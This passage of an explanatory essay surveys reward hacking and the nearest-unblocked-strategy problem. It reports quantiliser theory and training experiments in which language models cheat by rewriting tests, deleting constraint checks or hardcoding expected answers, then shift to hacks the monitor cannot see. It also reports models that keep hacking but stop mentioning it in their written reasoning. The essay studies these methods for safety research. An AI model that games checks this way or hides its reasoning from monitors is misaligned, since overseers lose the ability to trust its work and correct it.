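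Some learning algorithms provably find the best policy for their reward. Turner points out that if people learned this way and taking drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, they would eventually go there to take them. He thinks the proofs are irrelevant to real systems, because a system that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time, unless the reward matches task completion perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended much of Turner's reasoning but would have softened the claim to say that a system won't *necessarily* try to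 maximise reward.

Turner later added that his essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, without planning through a learned model of the world. He also said he hadn't analysed language models, which learn from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning starts. This gap seems important because a language model has already read about rewards and tests, so reinforcement learning can reinforce thoughts about them from the start.

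Even if Turner is right, most of the argument for nearest unblocked strategies still holds, because the training process searches for them whatever the model's aims are. A coding model that edits a test has only found a way to pass, not taken control of its reward. If the trainer penalises test edits and the model sometimes writes the expected answers into the program instead, training will reinforce that next. Turner's objection does weaken Yudkowsky's story, in which the AI itself plans each new way to produce happiness. Once training has stopped, the search continues only if the model's own aims drive it.

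*Confusion around the term reward hacking* warns against assuming that every model that games its tasks learned to do so from an exploitable reward. Training a model on documents about reward hacking can produce the same behaviour. Some people speculate that even a well-designed reward might produce it, by making a model so persistent that it cheats when honest methods fail. In such cases, patching the reward would not remove the cause.

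### Premise 2: nobody can list every neighbour

Yudkowsky gives noughts and crosses as an example of a game where this premise is false. Suppose a program's goal includes a large penalty for playing in the centre. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and a side square on two, so we can check that no other square is an equal substitute.

Banning the top left corner would work less well, because the top right corner is exactly as good. Even noughts and crosses has nearest unblocked strategies, but the programmer can see all four corners and ban them all. Nobody can find and ban every equivalent passage of text, because a language model that chooses among 50,000 word fragments at each step can produce about 10⁴⁷ different passages ten fragments long.

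A single word can prohibit a great many options, as "poisonous" does for an enormous number of substances. Yudkowsky replies that the word is simple only to humans. In terms of molecules, the boundary between poisonous and harmless is extremely complicated, and human minds compress it into one idea because we care about not being poisoned. An AI without that idea would need a very long description, and any mistake in it could leave a gap in the prohibition.

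Modern AI systems learn ideas from data, though, so they may not need the description. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests treating patches as examples from which the AI should work out the general rule. After a few bans on breaking vases of particular colours, a cleaning robot would conclude that it shouldn't break any vases. In a more ambitious example from the essay, an AI given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people might be able to infer that it mustn't imprison small children.

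A reader of the essay gave a technical reason for optimism. Neural networks tend to learn fairly simple, smooth functions, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for every colour but white. If a network's estimate of the penalty varies smoothly, it will also be high for actions close to a heavily penalised one. In the formal version of the problem, by contrast, the penalty ends abruptly at the edge of the banned region. Real training may therefore block many neighbouring actions that nobody mentioned.

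Another reader pointed out that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people press a button to give the reward, "reward comes from the button" may be a simpler explanation of the evidence than an account of why they press it. A system that learned the simpler rule would try to get control of the button. The essay also raises the concern that an AI might just learn to manipulate people, and its author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.

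### Premise 3: the criterion leaves something out

Chess is too complex for anyone to list every bad move, but a chess program doesn't need a list because it has an exact definition of winning. If it forces checkmate in a bizarre way, it has still done what its programmers wanted. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary early program that, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, it may well start moving the queen to the left edge.

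Exact rules for winning fully describe what people want from a game only if they want nothing except wins. Civilization III defines victory exactly, but endless forest-chopping was a problem because the designers also wanted players to enjoy playing.

Trainers who try to put more of what they want into a reward often get it slightly wrong. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions tend to mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, someone who wants a clean floor might reward a robot for the dust it collects, because collecting dust normally cleans the floor. The robot could then get a high reward by emptying its bag onto the carpet and collecting the dust again. If it were banned from emptying the bag indoors, it would still be rewarded for collecting dust rather than for a clean floor.

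If the AI fully understood what people value, programmers could tell it once to avoid low-value ways of doing the job and then stop patching. Yudkowsky doubts that programmers could convey such a complicated idea with labelled examples.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are much more hopeful in their essay *AI is easy to control*. Pope argues that human values are easy for a model to learn and to connect to its decisions. He therefore expects that, as models improve, we will get an aligned one before we get one capable of destroying civilisation. If this is right, growing ability corrects a model's criterion while also giving it new options.

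*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replies that the essay confuses knowing what people want with caring about it. It says nobody doubted that an advanced AI could work out what we want. Its example is evolution, which shaped people to have children, yet they invented birth control once they were clever enough, even though they understand what would spread their genes. An AI might likewise care about things that match our wishes in training but stop matching them when its circumstances or abilities change.

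The reply adds a thought experiment in which developers train an AI to think just as the mathematician John von Neumann did in a huge variety of situations. If von Neumann woke up as an AI, he might think that he isn't human and should find out what he really wants before helping the people who built him. So an AI that copies how someone thinks could still reach different conclusions if its motives are different.

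Pope was annoyed by this reply, whose author admitted to only skimming the essay. He said he and Belrose had been arguing about how easily a model bases its decisions on human values, not just about whether it knows them. He also rejects comparisons with evolution, because he thinks people turned out as they did for evolutionary reasons that have no counterpart in machine learning.

The main remaining disagreement is whether a model that has learned an idea will act on it. Evidence from coding agents is mixed. Many of the models that Zhong and colleagues tested cheated despite clear instructions, but some newer models rarely do. So a model's knowledge of what people want can evidently guide its behaviour much more reliably than it did in 2025, at least on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

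In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes objects that Pope and Belrose's case holds at most for AI trained like the language models of the time, which learned mainly by predicting human text and were then adjusted somewhat. He finds both the optimistic and the pessimistic arguments plausible for such systems. Today's coding agents are also trained heavily with reinforcement learning on tests, so it isn't clear how far Pope and Belrose's essay applies to them.

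### Premise 4: the options multiply

Patches on a system with fixed abilities and a fixed job have to survive only one search, but they have to survive another each time the system improves or gets new tools. Suppose the existing prohibitions have a 90% chance each time of covering every harmful new option that beats honest work. The chance that they hold 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With a 99% chance each time, it is about 82%. These figures are invented, and real successes and failures wouldn't be independent, but they show that the argument depends heavily on how good the prohibitions are. Premise 2 is only that programmers can't be sure they have covered everything, and they may still have done so most of the time.

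Yudkowsky worries that commercial pressure makes this worse. Developers have good reason to get today's system working without visible problems, and a narrow patch does that. The patch fails later, when the system is more capable and mistakes do more harm. *Quick takes* makes a related point using Newton's mechanics, which passed every test for a long time but turned out to be wrong at very high energies. People usually get to see their first theory fail and then write a better one, but they might not get that chance with an AI powerful enough to overthrow them.

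Byrnes adds that some systems could change without anyone upgrading them. Language models of the kind he discusses don't alter their weights while answering a question, so developers can reset one and repeat a test exactly. He expects future AI to learn continuously, as people do. Even reading a newspaper would change such a system slightly, so it would no longer be exactly the one its developers had tested.

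### Permitted lists

Yudkowsky recommends listing what the AI may do rather than what it may not. Any option the programmers forget or don't foresee is then blocked by default instead of allowed, so they no longer need to think of every option similar to a bad one.

A list of individual actions would be uselessly short, so the AI has to learn categories from examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the difficulty with numbers. Someone has a rule in mind and accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 but rejects 4, 14 and 28. Several rules fit these answers, and they treat new numbers differently:

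| Rule | Allows 7? | Allows 9? | Allows 23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | No | No |
| Only the four accepted examples | No | No | No |

"Odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it lets in numbers far beyond any the person approved. The last rule is the safest and allows nothing new. Arbital's goal is a boundary that is simple but lets in as little as possible, which points to one of the two middle rules. The examples alone don't show which of those is correct.

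*Worrying about the Vase* applies the idea to side effects. The AI gets a list of permitted changes to objects and is penalised for any other change according to how far it is from the closest permitted one. If "dirty plate becomes clean plate" is on the list and nothing on it resembles "whole vase becomes broken vase", the robot is penalised for breaking a vase of any colour, even if no one thought about vases when writing the list. The hope is that this will separate side effects from desired effects better than a general penalty for large effects would. An AI that builds a house for a homeless family shouldn't knock down the neighbours' houses for materials, but should still be free to improve the family's life.

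The main drawback of a permitted list is that it excludes good ideas nobody has listed. Riot's rule on new champions at international tournaments has a similar drawback, since it keeps out weak champions along with strong ones. People who run a permitted list will want to widen it whenever it blocks something useful, and a wide category can bring the original problem back. For example, a reasonable-sounding category such as "cheer people up" would include giving them heroin. The penalty on changes to objects also depends on how the AI divides the world into objects. An advertisement that persuades people to take drugs might not count as a forbidden change to any object.

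### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed weakening the search itself. Her design, the quantiliser, starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a person's. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best 10%, say, and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that is supposed to cure cancer. The AI could reduce cancer deaths by giving people some other fatal disease first. A maximiser might choose that plan if it scored well, but a quantiliser probably wouldn't, because people hardly ever do that.

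The mathematics is short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and let q be the fraction that the quantiliser keeps. Picking only from the best fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the quantiliser's probability Q(a) satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Suppose each action also has a hidden cost c(a), which the score leaves out and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

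expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour.

Even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, a quantiliser with q at 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and one with q at 1% causes at most a hundred times.

The earlier worked example had an exploit, two close variants of it, an unrelated exploit and honest play, which scored lowest. Suppose ordinary people use each of the four exploits once in a thousand attempts and otherwise play honestly.

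| How the system chooses | Chance of some exploit |
|---|---|
| Copies ordinary behaviour | 0.4% |
| Picks from the best 10% | 4% |
| Picks from the best 1% | 40% |
| Picks from the best 0.1%, or always takes the maximum | 100% |

When the top exploit is banned, a maximiser always switches to variant A, the nearest unblocked strategy. A quantiliser that picks from the best 10% uses variant A about 1% of the time before and after the ban, because people still rarely use it.

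*Explained simply quantilizers* says that drawing several actions from the base distribution and taking the best is easier and almost as good. With ten draws in this example, the chance of an exploit is 3.9%. The explanation also notes that training from human feedback often includes a related safeguard, a reward term that discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. It presents a theorem as the most valuable part of Taylor's work. If all you know about the hidden cost is that ordinary behaviour keeps it within some limit on average, no other method can guarantee a better result than a quantiliser.

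This kind of safety limits performance. A quantiliser based on human behaviour, with q at 10%, does about as well as people do on a good day. It will almost never find a brilliant plan that people wouldn't think of, because such plans are as rare in human behaviour as disastrous ones. Lowering q improves performance but weakens the guarantee. With q at 1%, the guarantee allows up to a hundred times the normal expected harm, which is little protection if ordinary behaviour is already fairly dangerous.

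MIRI stresses that a quantiliser's performance depends on the choice of base distribution, and that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. This is partly because the effects of repeated choices multiply. Picking from the best 10% of actions can make an action ten times more likely than under the base distribution, so doing this at each of six steps can make a particular sequence a million times more likely. Treating the whole plan as one choice avoids this, but then the designer needs a base distribution over whole plans.

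Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds and then tested the method. A quantiliser gives the best guarantee if the score can overrate an action but can underrate one only by up to a fixed amount. If the score can underrate actions by any amount but overrate them only by up to a fixed amount, either copying people or maximising the score gives a better guarantee. If both errors can be any size, only copying people is safe.

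Carey tested three simulated tasks, each with a score that didn't quite match the real aim. A car between two hills had to reach a finish line but scored points for being further to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward without falling but scored points for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the player wasn't supposed to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score for ever. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited all three. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over until it fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

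The quantilisers learned from only the higher-scoring recordings of people, and they beat reinforcement learning on the real aim in all three tasks. A quantiliser that kept the top 1% was much better at hopping than a system that copied all the recordings, but the quantilisers were somewhat worse than that system at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task in which Carey's theory gave them a guarantee.

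## What trained models do when one reward hack is penalised

Carey compared different ways of searching, but didn't test what replaces an exploit once it is penalised. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. In their main experiment, the model had three known ways to cheat. They penalised one and counted the model's use of all three. Alex Turner, who doubts that trained systems mainly seek reward, helped supervise the work.

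### Three ways to cheat at arithmetic

The task is based on the numbers game Countdown. The model gets a few whole numbers and has to reach a target by ordinary arithmetic, using each number exactly once. If the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57, one answer is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

The model receives two pieces of code. One states the puzzle and has a gap for the answer, and the other is a test that checks it. The model returns both, and earns full reward if the answer it returns passes the test it returns. It can therefore cheat by changing the test or the puzzle:

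| Hack | What the model changes | An answer that then passes |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial test | Replaces the test with one that always passes | Anything, even a blank |
| Constraint removal | Deletes the check that each number appears once | 83 − 10 − 10 − 6 |
| Problem substitution | Changes the numbers or the target | 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, with the target changed to 175 |

Ward and colleagues deliberately used a monitor that caught every trivial test and none of the other hacks. The model, Alibaba's small open Qwen3-8B, had first been trained on worked examples that included a few cheats. Before reinforcement learning, it used trivial tests on 2.0% of attempts, constraint removal on 1.6% and problem substitution on 0.8%.

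When the researchers trained the model on the reward alone, it learned to use trivial tests on most attempts. When they penalised flagged attempts, it stopped using trivial tests and instead removed the constraint check on about 26% of attempts. Penalties of different sizes produced much the same result. We should expect this from a narrow patch, because increasing the penalty for one hack doesn't penalise others.

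All three hacks earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't explain why the model adopted constraint removal over problem substitution. Constraint removal was twice as common at the start, and training amplifies successful behaviour that the model already produces. Constraint removal is also more similar to the penalised hack, since both weaken the test. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

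A trainer with only this monitor would probably be pleased with the penalised model. Ward and colleagues ranked the models by reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks, both of which such a trainer could observe. Excluding their own method, the top-ranked model was a penalised one that actually hacked on 28% of attempts.

The trained models also attempted exercises from LeetCode, a collection of programming problems, where they could see and edit a test. Models trained without a penalty replaced the test with a trivial one 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the penalised models. But the penalised models wrote the test's expected answers into their programs 28.8% of the time, nearly as often as the unpenalised models (31.2%) and far more often than the starting model (8.8%). Each average for the trained models comes from only three training runs, and the results vary a lot between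 runs. Still, the penalty seems to have taught the models to avoid trivial tests but very little about cheating in general.

### What colour is a banana?

A smaller experiment makes the mechanism easier to follow. SmolLM2-135M, a tiny language model, answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earns 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it earns another 0.1 points for using any of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". This bonus represents a flaw in a real reward. The monitor flags three of the words but misses "indeed".

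The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. It makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose a group contains the following four answers, and the trainer subtracts 10 points from the reward of each flagged answer, as Ward and colleagues did in this task.

| Answer | Reward | Compared with average | Reward with penalty | Compared with average |
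|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow | 1.0 | +0.175 | 1.0 | +5.175 |
| A banana is actually yellow | 1.1 | +0.275 | −8.9 | −4.725 |
| A banana is indeed yellow | 1.1 | +0.275 | 1.1 | +5.275 |
| A banana is actually green | 0.1 | −0.725 | −9.9 | −5.725 |

Without the penalty, training favours "actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" equally. With the penalty, "actually" quickly becomes less common. At first, the plain answer gains almost as much as "indeed", so the penalty seems to work.

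Once "actually" has disappeared, a group might consist of three plain answers and one with "indeed". The average reward is then 1.025, with each plain answer 0.025 below it and the "indeed" answer 0.075 above. These gaps are tiny, but the training method divides them by the spread of rewards in the group, so a tenth of a point can move the model about as much as ten points did earlier. In the experiment, the penalised model came to use "indeed" consistently.

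The penalty was a narrow patch because it left the bonus for "indeed" in place. Removing the bonus would have been a mechanism patch, but a real trainer often doesn't know that the reward has such a flaw.

Ward and colleagues built five more toy tasks, and some of the replacement hacks were very close to the originals. In one task, the model could earn extra reward by repeating a phrase it was supposed to write once, and the monitor missed repeats with other words in between. In another, it could copy a list instead of sorting it, and the monitor missed copies with commas between the entries. Across the six tasks, the penalised models hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. The result was similar when the researchers discarded flagged attempts instead of penalising them.

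The 26% is good evidence that a penalty can push a model into a neighbouring hack. But the tasks and monitors were chosen because penalties fail on them, and the study didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training, so the 26% shouldn't be read as an estimate of that rate.

### Removing what the model learned from cheating

Ward and colleagues' remedy, called GRAFT, leaves the reward alone. It uses the monitor to control which parts of the network learn from an attempt. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GRAFT freezes the original parameters and adds two small new sets, a "retain" set and a "forget" set. Training then works like this:

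1. The model attempts the task with both sets switched on.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag the attempt, training adjusts both sets.
3. If the monitor flags it, training adjusts only the forget set, by twice the usual amount.
4. Alongside this, the model practises with only the retain set switched on. In the arithmetic experiment, it practised on LeetCode problems that offered no way to cheat.
5. When training ends, the researchers delete the forget set.

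In the arithmetic task, the model used trivial tests on up to 38% of attempts while both added sets of parameters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget set, the model hacked on 1.6% of attempts, counting every kind of hack, which was below its starting rate of 4.7%. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version of the task that didn't allow cheating. Deleting parameters wasn't enough by itself, because the model still hacked on about 22% of attempts after the deletion when the researchers had let every training attempt adjust both sets.

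Surprisingly, this works even on hacks the monitor never saw. In the arithmetic task, it probably works because those hacks never became common. A model that already gets full reward from trivial tests gains nothing by switching to constraint removal. A penalty removes the reward for the easy hack, so the model can then gain by finding others.

That doesn't explain some of the toy tasks, where the model used undetected hacks throughout training and mostly lost them when the forget set was removed. Perhaps the forget set had learned something general about hacking that covered both detected and undetected hacks, but Ward and colleagues say their evidence for this is limited.

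Ward and colleagues also tried a version of GRAFT on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which learned from recorded attempts at programming tasks instead of making its own. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and they labelled only a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while a model trained on data with all the cheating removed cheated about 30% of the time. They acknowledge that we don't always want a model to refuse a direct instruction. Without the instruction, models trained with most of the methods they compared cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so GRAFT had little room to do better.

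GRAFT fails when a model comes to cheat on every attempt, because that leaves no honest attempts to learn from. This happened in one version of the sorting task, where an ordinary penalty did slightly better. In a toy addition task, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time after the researchers swapped which words the monitor could detect. It also often did worse than penalised models at the actual task.

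### When the penalty covers every hack

The arithmetic task originally came from Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, and in their experiments penalties worked rather well.

To find out how models learn to cheat, the researchers first trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. They then trained the others on worked examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini had written about 16,000 of these, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed their tests, which is a common way to filter training data. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. That was enough to make several of the models hack during reinforcement learning, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, finished with a hacking rate of 96.3%. In further experiments with three smaller models, a larger share of cheating examples made hacking start sooner.

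The worked examples also seem to have taught a particular hack. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test so that it returned "True". A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without the examples, changed the target every time. In one puzzle, both models had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The larger model reported that a search of simple combinations had found nothing and overrode the test, although an honest answer exists. The smaller one tried three calculations, got 175 from the last, and changed the target to 175.

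Khalifa and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B again with a penalty p for every hack:

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the test with a correct answer | 1 |
| Passes the test with a wrong answer | 1 − p |
| Fails the test | 0 |

Penalties of p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought hacking below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and honest solving recovered and kept improving. Instructions not to touch the test suppressed hacking faster but severely hurt honest solving. The stricter wording drove honest success to zero, and the milder one left it at about 40%. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, with hacking staying near zero and honest success reaching about 78%.

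Even the largest penalty leaves a hack worth 0.25, which is more than the model gets for failing. It is a little surprising that this works. The explanation is probably the group average again. Suppose a share h of the attempts at a puzzle are honest successes and a share k are hacks. The average reward is then h + (1 − p)k, and training makes hacks more common only if

1 − p > h + (1 − p)k.

When hacks are rare, this is roughly 1 − p > h. With p at 0.75, hacks spread only on puzzles that the model solves honestly less than a quarter of the time, and with p at 0.25 that threshold rises to three quarters. This is a simplification, since what a model learns on one puzzle affects the others, but it would explain why larger penalties worked better. It also suggests that a mild penalty works only if the model can usually solve the puzzles honestly.

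### How much the monitor can see

The two experiments used the same game and the same examples for the preparatory training. Their results most likely differ because one penalty covered more of the hacking than the other. In Countdown-Code, a wrong answer can pass only if the model has edited the test or the puzzle. A program can catch either edit by comparing the files the model returns with the originals, so the penalty applied to every hack. Ward and colleagues' monitor caught only one of the three kinds of hack.

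The paper's results support this reading. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, so it is hard to argue that the penalty was just too small. The paper also acknowledges, in its discussion of the sorting task, that a big enough penalty could solve the problem if the monitoring were better.

The penalised models' behaviour on other programming tasks supports the same conclusion. Khalifa and colleagues measured what share of the answers that passed the tests visible to the model did so by cheating. As they raised the penalty, this share fell from 38% to 15% on the HumanEval problems and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. The usual cheat on these tasks was writing the expected answers into the program. The arithmetic task doesn't allow this, so the penalty had never targeted it. Penalising every hack reduced this cheat, while penalising only trivial tests left it about as common as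 before. The two papers measure cheating differently, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

This still isn't a clean comparison. Khalifa and colleagues used an older Qwen model, and neither paper compared a complete monitor with a partial one on the same model. The two figures, below 20% and 26%, are also not so far apart. And since Qwen2.5-7B had been using one hack almost exclusively, penalising only that hack might have seemed to work just as well for a while.

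The effect of a penalty depends on which hacks the monitor misses, as well as how many. Suppose a hack earns 1 point, the same as an honest answer, and the penalty is 2. If the monitor misses half of all hacks at random, a hack earns 0 on average, compared with 1 for an honest answer. If it misses half because it can't detect one kind of hack, that kind still earns the full point and the model can learn to prefer it. Ward and colleagues deliberately built monitors with this kind of blind spot. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested missed a lot of cheating on larger software projects, and it would be optimistic to assume those misses were random.

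### Hacking that goes away and comes back

A model can also switch from one hack to another even when it isn't penalised. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models earned 0.5 points if their program compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. They could overwrite the tests, though nobody suggested this.

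Training went through three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 10:** Many attempts rewrote the tests, but badly. The models wrote new tests that still checked the program's output, and their own programs failed them.
- **Steps 10 to 25:** The models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems. They weren't good enough to succeed often.
- **From about step 25:** The models went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with statements that merely print something and can't fail. This soon took over.

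Both models did this in all five of their training runs. By the end of training, when they had access to the tests, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama hacked 78.9% of the time.

The early hack stopped because it wasn't rewarded, not because anyone had blocked it. So the later hack isn't strictly a nearest unblocked strategy, though it is a close variant. A trainer who checked the models at step 20 could have been misled like the programmers in Yudkowsky's story, whose AI went back to taking out the garbage.

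Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to hacking because honest work earned so little reward. They tested this by making the problems easier. Phi-4-mini then kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which still solved fewer, returned to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions, out of 256 attempts, could influence training at each step. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner. This second result is fairly strong evidence for their explanation, because the limit changes how much the model gains from honest work without making the problems harder.

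They also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing program looks like, which helped them hack better afterwards. That is more speculative. The models may simply have discovered by chance that a print statement earned reward.

These results complicate the advice to penalise hacks more thoroughly. Where honest success is rare, exploiting even a small gap in the monitor may be the model's best source of reward. Wu and Tang tried a broad penalty, using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku as a judge. They asked it only whether an attempt seemed to exploit the evaluation, without describing any particular hack. Phi-4-mini's hacking fell to 31.6% and Llama's to 23.6%, which is a big improvement, but both models still hacked often.

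Their own method uses the model's internal activity as the monitor. They took 60 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence about taking a shortcut and one about doing the job properly. In one pair, the shortcut was closing customer-support tickets without fixing the problem. They used the average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of sentence to calculate a "shortcut" score for programming attempts. The method reduces the reward of attempts that score above average for their group.

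As with the image-generator reward, attempts that look clean get no bonus, because a bonus would reward the model for hiding the signal. The better version of the method cut hacking to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama. Phi-4-mini then solved 12.0% of new LeetCode problems honestly, up from 1.2% without the method. A model that had never been able to edit the tests solved 15.2%. Wu and Tang accept that restricting access is generally the simpler fix, but they gave the models access in order to study the hacking.

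### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This makes cheating easier to catch, because a model will often write that it is about to override a test. But training can change the reasoning as well as the behaviour. If a penalty depends on the reasoning, the smallest change that avoids the penalty is for the model to keep using the hack and stop mentioning it.

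Khalifa and colleagues describe an early case that Baker and colleagues reported in 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini first learned obvious hacks, such as rewriting the scripts that graded it. Under more training pressure, it still hacked at a high rate but kept its intentions out of its reasoning.

Google found something similar in a small training run that it analysed to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the course of training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

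If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects a similar rise in hacks, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by much less than 61%. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would have been 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but in far fewer words.

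This was a small run that wasn't part of any model Google released, so the exact figures may not carry over to bigger runs. Google also did a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and that model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. Training on the reasoning therefore probably caused the first model to mention hacks less.

According to *Google 將推出目前最強大的 Gemini 4 Argon 也搭配最強監控防止失控*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, Google monitors the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model when the model is in use. A similar system monitors training and alerts a team of people if something looks wrong. Google avoids feeding the monitor's findings directly back into training, so that Argon doesn't learn to change its reasoning to get past the monitor.

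## AI systems playing against rules that are being patched

In the training experiments, researchers changed a reward and watched what a model learned instead. AI systems have also played games and operated in simulated rule systems while someone else closed the loopholes they found. The earliest well-known case is more than forty years old.

### Eurisko's two fleets

Trillion Credit Squadron is a tournament version of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet of up to 100 warships on a budget of a trillion credits, and the better design usually wins. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won the tournament in 1981 with a fleet he developed with his program Eurisko.

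According to *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, Eurisko altered a fleet, simulated a battle, and turned the differences between winner and loser into rules of thumb for the next alteration. It started with about twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated that a fleet like this was best, and most entrants brought one.

Eurisko ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost only 5. But Eurisko still had 81 ships against the enemy's 15, and after five exchanges the enemy had no ships left.

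The program also found oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. It also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary enemy ships couldn't hit. In the final, Lenat said that whenever he was losing, he would leave only this ship in the line, repair all the others and start again. His opponent surrendered without fighting.

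The organisers banned repairs for 1982. This was a mechanism patch, because the tiny ship had been valuable mainly for giving players time to repair the others. Players could still build one, but Lenat says it was now nearly useless. The new rules also made large guns much cheaper.

Lenat's computer directory at Stanford contained a draft of possible rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), in a file dated 4 February 1982. Housman proposed the repair ban and limits on missiles, which weighed nothing and never ran out. He also wanted to stop designers from fitting single weapons just to absorb damage, as Eurisko had done with lasers. Lenat's paper confirms the repair ban, but it's unclear how many of the other proposals the organisers adopted. Housman mentions that many human players also tried to get round the limit on pilots by using robots,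 and he suggested a more specific ban on robots.

Lenat won again in 1982. Most of his ships were now very fast and had no armour, though they still had no large guns. This doesn't look much like a nearest unblocked strategy, since the new fleet reversed the main feature of the old one. Lenat doesn't explain in detail why it won, so the two fleets may still have shared some source of strength. He does say that Eurisko's general rules of thumb survived the changes, including the rule that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. A player's knowledge of a game can evidently remain useful after a patch even when the old strategy no longer works.

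Lenat credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he checked the results, threw out bad rules of thumb and rewarded good ones. A sceptical forum post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, argues that even 40% was probably generous to the program. The runner-up in 1981 also used heavily armoured ships, in a similar but less extreme fleet.

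According to a later retelling on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI, the organisers changed the rules a week before the 1982 contest and then threatened to cancel the competition if Lenat entered again. Both details come from Lenat himself, who was interviewed for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). He told Johnson that the organisers announced the *final* rules about a week before the contest, but the February draft suggests he already knew what some of the changes might be. Lenat's own paper mentions neither the late announcement nor the threat, and in it he writes that he is looking forward to the 1983 tournament.

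### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than human players. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an attacking program that was trained specifically to beat KataGo and won 97% of their games, even though it loses to human amateurs. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo doesn't detect that the ring is in danger, and the attacker captures it.

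The researchers had found an earlier exploit, based on passing, that they could patch by hand, according to their website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The ring attack was harder to deal with. The rules of Go allow it, so defenders had to change KataGo rather than ban the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice positions:** KataGo's developer had it practise from board positions that contained rings.
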